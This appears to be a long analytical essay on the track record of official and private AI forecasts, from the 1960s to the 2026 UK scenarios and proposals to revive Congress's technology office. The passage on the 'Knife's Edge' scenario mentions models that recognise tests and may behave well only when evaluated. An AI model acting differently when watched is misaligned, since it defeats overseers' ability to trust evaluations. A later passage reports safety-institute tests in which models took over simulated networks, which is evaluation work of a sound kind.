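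The 20-year forecast runs until October 2036. It hasn't failed yet, because today's models still misread pictures that people find easy and so don't match people at everything. But "very unlikely" already looks overconfident, because a single model can do a large part of the mental work that people do and there are still ten years left.

One of the council's supporting arguments has failed. It wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI had made little progress, and that nobody could generalise a narrow program because each application seemed to need its own methods. Language models, which handle many applications, grew out of the very narrow task of predicting the next word of a text.

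### Signs to watch for

The most useful forecasts in the 2016 document have no dates. Officials asked researchers how the government would recognise that general AI might be approaching, and the National Science and Technology Council published the researchers' three kinds of answer.

| Sign | Example given in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot that cleans a house as well as a person | True of much computer work, not of housework |
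| One method replaces several | A method that covers applications which used to need different ones | Transformers handle text, images, sound and computer code |
| Learning carries over to new tasks | A program that translates English into Spanish quickly learns Chinese into French, or poetry in Russian | Language models do this routinely |

The first evidence of the third sign came a month later, when Google researchers reported that a program trained to translate between English and Japanese, and between English and Korean, could also translate directly between Japanese and Korean. GPT-3 provided much stronger evidence in 2020. An official tracking these signs would then have had good reason to question the forecast of "at least decades", two years before ChatGPT.

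The council recommended that the subcommittee track such milestones and report regularly to senior officials, but the administration it advised had only three months left in office. The council also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive about their research, which has since happened.

### Forecasts that need no date

Two other official reports of the period were not specific about timing. The foreword to the UK Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence*, from 2016, says that AI could be as transformative "in our lifetimes" as steam power was in the 19th century. This now looks like a good judgement of AI's importance, but "in our lifetimes" could mean half a century or more. The foreword also suggests that AI could be used in the "near future" for everything from driverless cars to eradicating infectious diseases. Driverless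 taxis now operate in several cities, but AI has not eradicated any disease.

In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarises a forum held for GAO's report to the House science committee. GAO told Congress that June that the participants came from universities, companies, government and non-profit organisations. They concentrated on cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. They expected AI to have far-reaching effects even if it stopped improving.

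That was sensible advice for a committee that had to legislate about existing products, and it was also very safe as a forecast. Banks and police forces were already using AI, so the forecast would be correct if they simply continued. It didn't help legislators anticipate how quickly AI would improve, which turned out to matter more.

### Thirty-two futures, reduced to five

In 2023 the British government was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park that November. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) collected the views of more than 50 experts on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

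The office handled disagreement about general AI much better than the White House had, because it reported the spread of predicted dates without turning it into a consensus. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the year by which human-level AI was given a 50 per cent chance ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts the office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, or said "never". Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of general AI was possible within five to ten years, but the office warned that these companies had a commercial interest in sounding confident.

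The Government Office for Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often underestimates or overestimates technological progress, and it chose to write scenarios instead. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains how it wrote them.

Staff and outside experts first listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each group, they described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 (2⁵) possible futures.

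They then checked all 40 pairs of extremes from different axes for combinations that made no sense. Ruling out a world with high capability and low use, for instance, would have removed eight of the 32 futures, because the other three axes can combine in eight ways. Thirteen futures remained. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting, and the office didn't ask them which were most likely.

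Finally, the detail was put back and each future was scored from 1 to 5 on every axis. The table describes the two ends of each axis and gives a rough judgement of where things stand now.

| Axis | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI answers requests under human supervision | Early general AI acts alone, even in the physical world, and improves itself | Above the middle; AI works alone for long periods, mostly on computers |
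| Access | Large companies control the leading models | Start-ups and open-source developers compete with them | Below the middle; a few companies lead, but models that anyone can download follow within months |
| Safety | Safeguards lag behind and nobody can explain how models work | Safeguards are reliable and keep up | Below the middle |
| Use | Few attractive products and a distrustful public | AI is part of daily life and business | Around the middle; hundreds of millions of people use it weekly, but only about a quarter of British firms do |
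| Global cooperation | Conflict, rival rules and broken supply chains | Shared rules and resources | Low; Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 AI summit |

The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against them. The office left out mostly pleasant futures for the same reason. Readers who treat the five scenarios as what experts expected will therefore think the experts were more pessimistic than they were.

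### What was supposed to happen in 2025

The scenarios are set in 2030, but the office gave each one "key turning points in 2025", which can be checked in 2026. The scores below follow the order of the axes: capability, access, safety, use and cooperation.

| Scenario | Scores | Imagined for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5, 5, 1, 2, 1 | Conflict interrupts the supply of chips, and open-source developers turn to systems that need less computing | No such interruption, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap, capable open models |
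| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4, 1, 5, 3, 1 | A shortage of data centres pushes companies towards specialised AI | Companies spent far more on data centres and kept improving general models |
| AI "Wild West" | 3, 5, 2, 3, 2 | Criminals get easy AI tools for fraud, and authoritarian states export cheap AI | Both happened, though criminals already had such tools in 2023 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5, 1, 4, 5, 2 | A new design ends fears that progress is slowing, and AI leads to a major medical breakthrough | Training models to reason brought large gains; no medical breakthrough on that scale |
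| AI Disappoints | 1, 1, 4, 2, 3 | Delays and errors cause an AI bust and a brief financial crisis | Investment kept growing |

The "Wild West" story matched events best, but its moderate score for capability now looks too low. Its most perceptive point was that British people and companies would find AI from authoritarian states cheap and useful but remain wary of it. It deserves less credit as a forecast for the public than as one for civil servants, because the office finished the text in January 2024 but didn't publish it until April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's models made headlines around the world.

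"Knife's Edge" came closest to predicting AI's capabilities. It describes a system that can work on one task for days or weeks, and testers who can't tell whether it behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Models in 2026 often finish a day's programming alone, and researchers already have to deal with models that can recognise tests. But it also assumes that businesses use AI almost everywhere and that safety has nearly kept up with capabilities, and neither is true so far.

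The clearest failure is "AI Disappoints", a scenario in which AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and usually needs close supervision. Models could handle both complex reasoning and high-quality video by 2025. The office had wanted its five scenarios to cover the plausible range, but AI passed the lower limit of that range on capability about five years early.

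The Government Office for Science wrote that none of the five scenarios would describe the real future, which would probably contain elements of all of them. That is reasonable for a tool for testing policies, but officials cannot tell from it whether to spend more time preparing for a boom or a bust. Even a rough ranking of the scenarios by likelihood would have helped them decide.

### The plain forecasts did better

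Alongside the stories, the office listed developments it considered fairly certain. It correctly expected leading models to keep improving for the next few years, a few companies to stay in front, and AI to make fraud and disinformation worse. It also correctly predicted that the big companies would quickly catch up if open-source developers made an important advance.

The Government Office for Science's October 2023 paper also listed abilities that some experts expected models to gain next: working with more kinds of data, adapting to individual users, writing longer texts, solving harder mathematics, analysing data and handling less common languages. Models did all six within about two years. The forecasts were not difficult, since the list has no dates and the companies were already working on most of it.

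They also gave little idea of how fast AI would improve. The same paper says that models of 2023 could fail at "very simple" mathematics problems. Its forecast that models would get better at mathematics would hardly have led a reader to expect OpenAI's models to settle a 1991 research conjecture three years later.

More helpfully, the office listed what would have to go wrong for progress to falter: a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from larger models, a lack of good data, or disappointing demand. Officials could watch for these problems, much as they could for the White House's milestones. None has stopped progress so far. Gains from making models larger became harder to get, but companies found new ones by training models to reason.

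### The lowest score moves up

By 2026 the earlier scenarios needed replacing. On 15 June the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it wrote with the UK AI Security Institute and the science ministry. The method is almost the same as before, with loss of jobs added as a sixth axis, and the office again excluded likelihoods from its scope.

The five new scenarios follow three paths for AI progress by 2030. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In the middle path, it matches most people at most of these tasks, and in the fastest, it outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

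| 2026 scenario | Closest scenario from 2023 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | AI no longer fails; it spreads slowly |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Capability score cut from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None | New, and mostly favourable |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Use raised from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | Knife's Edge | Safety cut from 4 to 1 |

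The cut in the capability score for "Open Frontier" is misleading because the scale changed. A score of 1 meant gradual improvement on the chatbots of the day in the 2023 edition, but in the 2026 edition it means systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026. The new 1 probably describes a more powerful system than the old 3 did, so the scores aren't comparable across editions. Some scores also differ within the 2026 edition. For example, an annex gives "Slow Burn" a 2 for access, but the story itself gives it a 3.

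In other ways the new edition is easier to check. It compares how fast businesses take up AI in each story with the uptake of an earlier technology: electricity in "Slow Burn", the internet in "Open Frontier" and smartphones in "Augmented Growth". Both slower stories also include a fall in the value of AI companies in 2028.

The lower limit may again be too low. In "Slow Burn", AI in 2030 is still poor at producing new insights, but four months after publication OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which required new insights. The office's forecast is still partly defensible, because the story allows AI to outperform experts wherever a computer can verify the answer, as it can with a proof. The limit may still hold in subjects such as medicine, where finding out whether an idea is right takes years of trials.

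The Government Office for Science also gives two very different rates of growth in the length of tasks that AI models can finish. It cites METR's figures for software tasks, which rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. In an annex, the office says the length doubles about every seven months across many subjects. At that rate, four minutes would have grown to only 39 minutes over the same period. Both figures may be correct, because the seven-month figure is an average over a longer period and more kinds of task. But an official deciding whether "Take-Off" is realistic would reach quite different answers depending on which figure they used.

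### Testing again instead of forecasting

Governments now repeat measurements of AI to track its progress, as John Carroll of ALPAC proposed for machine translation in 1966.

The *International AI Safety Report* compiles other researchers' results. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The group soon decided that one edition a year was too slow, and published short updates that October and November and a second edition in February 2026.

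The UK AI Security Institute itself tested more than 30 leading models between November 2023 and its first public trends report in December 2025, according to the institute's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Publication | What it reported | What overtook it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | The abilities of models up to early December 2024 | Test results for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers | Before publication |
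| The same | AI can't carry out long programming or research projects alone | Models often finish programming tasks that take a person a day or more | Within two years |
| Its update of October 2025 | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils | Proof of a research conjecture | One year |
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Models complete about half of beginner-level hacking tasks | Models take over a whole simulated company network | One year |

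Most of these statements described AI at the time of writing, so becoming outdated doesn't make them errors. Bengio handled the first case well by adding a note about o3 to the January 2025 edition and warning that progress might be faster than the main text suggested. Even so, how quickly the statements became outdated matters to anyone who relies on a single edition.

The results are much more useful when the tests continue for several years. The institute found that models completed about 10 per cent of beginner-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about 50 per cent in 2025. It also found that they had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise" in chemistry and biology, at least on its tests. Readers can use a series of results like this to make a forecast with a stated rate of improvement, which they could not do with the consensus or the scenarios.

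If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete has kept doubling every eight months, as the institute estimated, models should now manage tasks nearly three times as long as they could a year ago. Two results from the past year allow a rough check. In April 2026 a model broke through the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. In December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both of these OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run.

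That looks faster than the trend, although nobody has estimated how many hours the network would take a human. The test was also easier for the models in some respects, because no defenders were trying to stop them and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start.

Once models pass a test every time, it can't measure further improvement, and the testers have to build a harder one. The trend line then joins results from different tests, and its slope depends partly on how much harder the new test is.

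The reported length of programming tasks that AI can complete also depends on the success rate required. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gave half an hour, based on success in 80 per cent of attempts. In June the Government Office for Science gave 12 hours, based on success in 50 per cent of attempts and including a newer model. Both figures are defensible, but they would give a minister very different ideas of what AI could do.

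### How forecasters outside government did

Private forecasters have faced the same uncertainty and usually given numbers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of their AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments on world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

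The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had solved 94 per cent by September.

Official bodies tend to rely on independent experts and discount what companies say. In 2023 the Government Office for Science gave a good reason to do so, since companies that want investors have an incentive to exaggerate. But it also pointed out that people inside the companies may know more about the next models than anyone else. Over these 18 months that knowledge seems to have mattered more than the exaggeration, which is awkward for official bodies.

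Generalizing from this would be risky. Todd's questions came from one period of very rapid growth, and the same advances in AI drove both the companies' revenue and the test scores, so his results are closer to one observation than to dozens. In a slump, the order could easily reverse, making the company leaders the least accurate. The market forecasts for expert systems in the 1980s also looked good for the first few years.

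An outside panel still expects the largest changes to come much later than many company leaders do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

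The panel's answers give a sense of how likely different outcomes are, which the British scenarios lack. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks from 2029, about two decades before the panel's median dates. The panel would presumably consider this scenario possible but unlikely. The government presents it as one of five, without suggesting that it deserves less attention than the others.

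The experts' median of 2050 is 24 years after the poll. When the White House published its consensus in 2016, the survey it cited, by Müller and Bostrom, had a median of 2040, also 24 years away. The date has moved later, as the dates in the Japanese cancer forecasts did, but the target has also become harder. Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is much easier than beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk job.

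Todd's results don't show that 2050 is too late either. Most of the forecasts he scored were for a year or two ahead, and people who underestimate next year's models may still be right about how long the last and hardest occupations will take.

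## Which institutional features go with accurate forecasts

In Benjamin Todd's count, the leaders of AI companies forecast better than independent experts. But in the 1980s, the companies selling expert systems and the market researchers who wrote about them made worse forecasts than Congress's analysts. A fair comparison needs cases from several decades, because an arrangement that improves forecasts during a boom can make them worse during a slump. In the table, a body "grades itself" if it later compares its own forecasts with what happened.

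| Forecast | Question | Who judged, and their stake | Horizon | Consensus needed | Checkable claims | Grades itself | Tests machines | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC on machine translation, 1966 | Narrow: is it worth funding? | Researchers, two of them disillusioned with the field | Not stated | Yes | Few | No | Yes | Right for decades, wrong about demand |
| Lighthill on AI, 1973 | Narrow: is it worth funding? | One outsider | 25 years | No | Some | No | No | Right on general AI, wrong on several single abilities |
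| Office of Technology Assessment on mail, 1982 | Narrow: what will happen to the post? | Staff and contractors | About 20 years | No | Many | No | No | Badly wrong |
| Office of Technology Assessment on AI, 1985 | Broad: research policy | Staff, advised by AI researchers | About 10 years | No | Few | No | No | Right on the slump, missed neural networks |
| Army technology study, 1992 | Broad: all of ground warfare | Over 100 experts, some with a field to promote | 15–30 years | Yes, with dissent in notes | Some | No; the Army paid for a review | No | Too optimistic |
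| Academies on computing performance, 2011 | Narrow: can growth continue? | Engineers, some from chip firms | About 10 years | Yes | Many | No | No | Mostly right, missed neural networks |
| Japan's surveys, from 1971 | Broad: hundreds of topics | Thousands of specialists | Up to 30 years | No, but feedback favours it | Nearly all | Yes | No | About 70% at least partly right |
| US job projections, from the 1960s | Narrow: how many jobs? | Government statisticians | About 10 years | No | All | Yes | No | Good on totals |
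| White House on general AI, 2016 | Broad: AI policy | Officials reporting experts' views | 20 years | No, but reported one | Few | No | No | Not due, looks overconfident |
| UK AI Security Institute, from 2023 | Narrow: what can models do now? | Staff testers | Mostly the present | No | Nearly all | Repeats its tests | Yes | Accurate, soon out of date |

Ten cases are weak evidence about which of the table's seven features go with accurate forecasts. Suppose that no feature affects accuracy, that each is present in five cases, and that five of the ten records are good. A given feature's presence or absence would still correctly separate good records from poor ones in at least eight of the ten cases about 21 per cent of the time (52 of 252 possible arrangements). If the features are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the seven does this well is 1 − 0.79⁷, or about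 80 per cent. The cases also aren't a random sample, since people remember some of these reports because of how they turned out.

### Pairs that share most features

The Office of Technology Assessment's studies of mail and AI are useful to compare because they were published three years apart and used much the same procedure. The mail study was badly wrong and the AI study was mostly right, so the procedure can't explain the difference. The subject probably explains it, because the mail forecast depended on what customers would want. The mail study also gave figures for particular years, while the AI study mostly gave warnings. Checkable claims are more useful to readers, but they also make mistakes easier to see.

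The American and Canadian reports of 1985 on expert systems drew on much the same evidence. The analysts working for Congress issued a warning, while Letendre, working for a Canadian department that promoted industry, predicted a boom. Each report's purpose seems to have shaped its conclusion, although the Americans also had many outside advisers and Letendre wrote alone.

ALPAC and Lighthill both advised funders on whether to keep paying. Both were largely pessimistic, and both were right for at least a generation. Their good record is partly due to when they wrote, because until about 2020 almost anyone who said that AI would not do something difficult soon was right. The European Parliament's technology panel was similarly pessimistic about general AI in June 2020 and was soon wrong.

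A narrow question doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the mail study shows, but broad studies can miss major advances because their organisers usually divide the subject among panels. Lyons and colleagues argue that such advances often come from several fields at once. Radar needed microwave generators, antennas and displays, which came together only in 1936, and separate panels on each would have had trouble foreseeing it. Finland's analysts made a similar mistake when they scored chatbots and speech recognition as separate technologies.

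Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate in the Tauri Group's much larger sample, and nothing in the table contradicts that. Lighthill's 25-year forecast is at most a weak exception, because he was predicting that something would *not* happen.

The two bodies that tested machines described the technology of their day well. Testing probably helps with forecasts a year or two ahead, which depend largely on knowing the current state of the technology. It didn't help ALPAC forecast demand, because testing a machine can't measure demand.

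The evidence that grading past forecasts improves later ones is weak. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has checked its projections for decades, but they had not become more accurate by 1999. The share of topics in Japan's surveys that were fully realized fell, though the later topics were harder. Finland's committee ranked neural networks first after revising its method, but their importance was fairly clear by then. Grading is still worthwhile because it helps readers judge how far to trust a forecaster.

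### Do insiders expect too much?

Many people assume that researchers predict too much progress, because they believe in their field and need money for it, and that outsiders predict too little. The older cases fit this assumption quite well. Lighthill was right to doubt the dates that scientists gave him, and the Army's panels were far more often too optimistic than too cautious.

In recent years insiders have also expected too little progress. The Japanese specialists of 2019 and the AI experts in Todd's count both underestimated it, though superforecasters and the public did so by more. Insiders have therefore usually expected more progress than outsiders in both periods, but the speed of progress changed. Someone choosing a panel would need to know in advance how fast progress will be, which the panel is supposed to forecast.

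"Insider" also covers people with very different motives, including the two members of ALPAC who had lost faith in machine translation.

The Army study provides a small test of whether panel members' professional interests affect their forecasts. The electronics and optics panels each expected neural networks to succeed on their own kind of hardware, while the computing panel, which had no hardware to promote, was the most cautious. Lyons and colleagues warn that group members may "try to sway the group to emphasize their particular areas", and suggest appointing people with broad experience and a few futurists.

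But people with a stake in a technology often know the most about it. Two NVIDIA employees sat on the National Academies' 2011 committee on computing, which presented NVIDIA's own programming system as a model for the future. This could have looked like advertising, but it turned out to be one of the committee's best judgements. In a chapter on bias, the Academies advise forecasters to ask who would gain or lose most from the technology. Readers can use the answer to decide where to be careful, but not which way to correct the forecast.

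### Did neutrality make the Office cautious?

Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) explains the Office of Technology Assessment's neutrality as a strategy for survival. Experts who work for a president answer to one person and can take his side. The Office served dozens of committee chairs and members from both parties, any of whom could turn against it, so it had good reason to keep its policy preferences to itself.

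The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes the Office of Technology Assessment as in trouble by 1977. The founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chairman had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the Office. A newspaper columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept the Office out of party disputes.

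Critics disagree about whether the strategy worked. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that it won the Office respect but no supporters willing to fight for it, and that a more partisan agency might have survived. The essay cites Kunkle's warning that an agency which dodges controversy "risks becoming invisible". Conservatives in the 1980s complained that the Office was too partisan. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 1984 Heritage Foundation paper that accused some of the Office's staff of trying to discredit missile defence. The Service also cites Richard Sclove's objection that no assessment can be objective, because analysts make value judgements when they decide what to study and how.

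These arguments are mostly about policy advice, and the Office was not especially timid in its forecasts. It made its mail forecast confidently and warned bluntly about missile defence. In 1984 the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and the Office refused.

The Office of Technology Assessment was also less neutral in practice than its reputation suggests. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), five of its staff members reviewed 18 of its reports and found explicit or implicit recommendations in seven. Many of their colleagues wrongly believed that the law forbade recommendations.

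If politics weakened the Office's foresight, it probably did so by influencing which subjects the Office studied, since the committee chairs on the board resisted the second director's list of long-term priorities.

### What agreement removes

In several of these cases, the best forecast appears outside the agreed text. Pierce made his remark about scale in a separate statement, not in ALPAC's report, and the strongest claim for neural networks in DARPA's study was one participant's opinion. The White House put the experts' full range of dates for general AI in a footnote.

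The National Academies list three ways group forecasts go wrong: a dominant member makes others change their opinions, irrelevant information influences the result, or members conform to the prevailing view. The Delphi method reduces these problems by keeping answers anonymous, but its medians can still hide useful opinions, as happened in Japan before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors.

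This doesn't show that minorities are usually right, because readers today notice the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest, such as the scientists who expected machine intelligence in the 1980s. Testing whether consensus makes reports less accurate would require grading every minority view from a set of reports, and most reports don't record them.

A body can also miss a minority view even if it doesn't require agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment's staff didn't need their advisers' consent, but they left out neural networks in 1985, probably because hardly anyone they consulted worked on them. Whom a body consults may matter more than how it combines their answers.

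### Three official reviews

The 1993 review of the Office was about policy analysis, so it contains little directly about forecasts. For the review, four former congressional staff described what made a good report. They agreed most strongly on readability, objectivity and timeliness, and accuracy appeared only among the other criteria. They may have taken accuracy for granted, but an agency that hears this from its customers has little reason to spend money checking old forecasts.

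Eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of the options they offered, such as their costs, effectiveness or unintended results. When the reviewers asked how project teams had developed and analysed the options, the most common answers were staff brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking", each used in about half the sample.

The reviewers also found better policy analysis in 13 reports that started from a problem than in five that started from a technology. They suggested that today's problems may be easier to understand than tomorrow's, and cautioned that the sample was small. This finding fits the Office's general, gradual shift from early warning to answering committees' questions.

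One former project director complained that the Office had no programme for its divisions to learn from one another. The Office would therefore have struggled to pass on lessons from a failed forecast, even if somebody had noticed the failure.

The National Academies' 2010 study of disruptive technologies was about how to forecast them. The Pentagon's research directorate and the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to know how to build a system that would forecast continuously instead of producing a report every decade or so. The academies recommended that the system keep its old predictions so that people could compare the accuracy of different methods. They also recommended outside audits and contributors from many countries and age groups. They thought forecasters too often ask only older, established experts. For a 20-year forecast in medicine, where people tend to do outstanding work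 in their forties and fifties, they would ask researchers now in their thirties.

This advice is sensible, but it rests more on research about groups and ageing than on tests of forecasts. It is also hard to keep a forecasting system running. The study describes a prediction market run by the magazine *Popular Science* that had more than 37,000 users at its peak but closed after two years, before any long-range forecast could come due.

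The study put more weight on reducing surprise than on accuracy. But surprise can be measured too, by counting the developments that forecasts omitted. The grader would also have to count false alarms, because a system that warned about everything would omit nothing and still be useless.

Government users may have little interest in long-range forecasts. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) draws on interviews with staff at 11 federal organisations, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Institutes of Health and GAO. The study was for IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, which was developing automated forecasting tools. Interviewees distrusted such tools and insisted that analysts should interpret the results.

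The agencies had a greater need for help keeping up with existing technology. They had too much to read, and some technologies developed faster than they could follow. As a result, agencies that were supposed to watch for emerging technologies were often studying ones already available. How far ahead an office looked also depended on the decisions it had to make. Offices that had to respond to threats looked up to five years ahead, those that funded research looked five to 20, and those that advised on infrastructure or long-term strategy looked 20 to 30.

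### Accuracy and the closure of 1995

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment had a budget of about $22 million and 190 jobs. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said that the office did good work but duplicated the work of other agencies. Some members of Congress tried to save most of the office by moving it into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million, but the plan failed.

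In his interview with Statecraft, Blair gave three reasons for the closure. Committee chairs knew the Office well but ordinary members did not, and a third of the membership had just changed. Abolishing an agency was a convenient symbol that had little downside. The Office's reports also often came late. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that the Office closed because too few members found it useful, although it was credible and fair.

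The Congressional Research Service summarises the complaints made about the Office of Technology Assessment over the years: slow reports, bias, cost, too narrow a group of users, too little public input and uneven treatment of ethical questions. Inaccurate forecasts are not among them. Newt Gingrich, then the new Speaker of the House, did accuse the Office of giving "inadequate and often bad advice", but he was attacking its staff as liberal Democrats.

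The dispute over missile defence came closest to being about accuracy. The Heritage Foundation reported that experts at the Pentagon's missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory had questioned the technical accuracy of the 1984 paper. Three reviewers chosen by Gibbons backed the paper, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Blair, who was there at the time, doesn't think the dispute was the main cause of the closure.

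The Office's mail forecast was already badly wrong by then, and it would have been a much fairer target for critics than the warning about missile defence.

### GAO's unit and the attempts at revival

Congress gradually gave part of the work to GAO. In 2001 it set aside up to $500,000 for a trial, in which GAO studied fingerprint, face and other biometric technologies for border control with advice from 35 outside experts. In 2019 GAO created a larger science and technology unit with 49 staff and planned to expand it to as many as 140. By April 2020 GAO had published only 16 technology assessments.

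Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes this unit as shaped by its predecessor's rise and fall, but Blair thinks it lacks the peer review and access to experts that gave the old assessments their strength. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, ordered by Congress, found that no agency was clearly responsible for regularly scanning for future developments on Congress's behalf. It recommended a small new advisory office to do this and stronger teams at GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

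Supporters of the old Office have kept trying to bring it back. Reviving it wouldn't strictly require a new law, because Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the act that created it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final budget left the money out.

The latest attempt began on 29 October 2026, when four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. According to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), the sponsors mainly argue that Congress needs its own expertise and unbiased advice. They also want assessments of "what is on the horizon". One sponsor, Sean Casten, asked how many revolutionary technologies Congress had failed to fund in favour of dead ends. This is a forecasting question that the old Office's reports could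 help answer.

Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the bill to revive the office does not specify a funding amount and requires the office to work with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year.

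These rules deal with the complaints about lateness and duplication, but they may not help with forecasting. Two weeks is enough time to describe what a technology can do now, but hardly enough to study where it is going. Experts who stay for a year would also leave before most of their forecasts could be checked.
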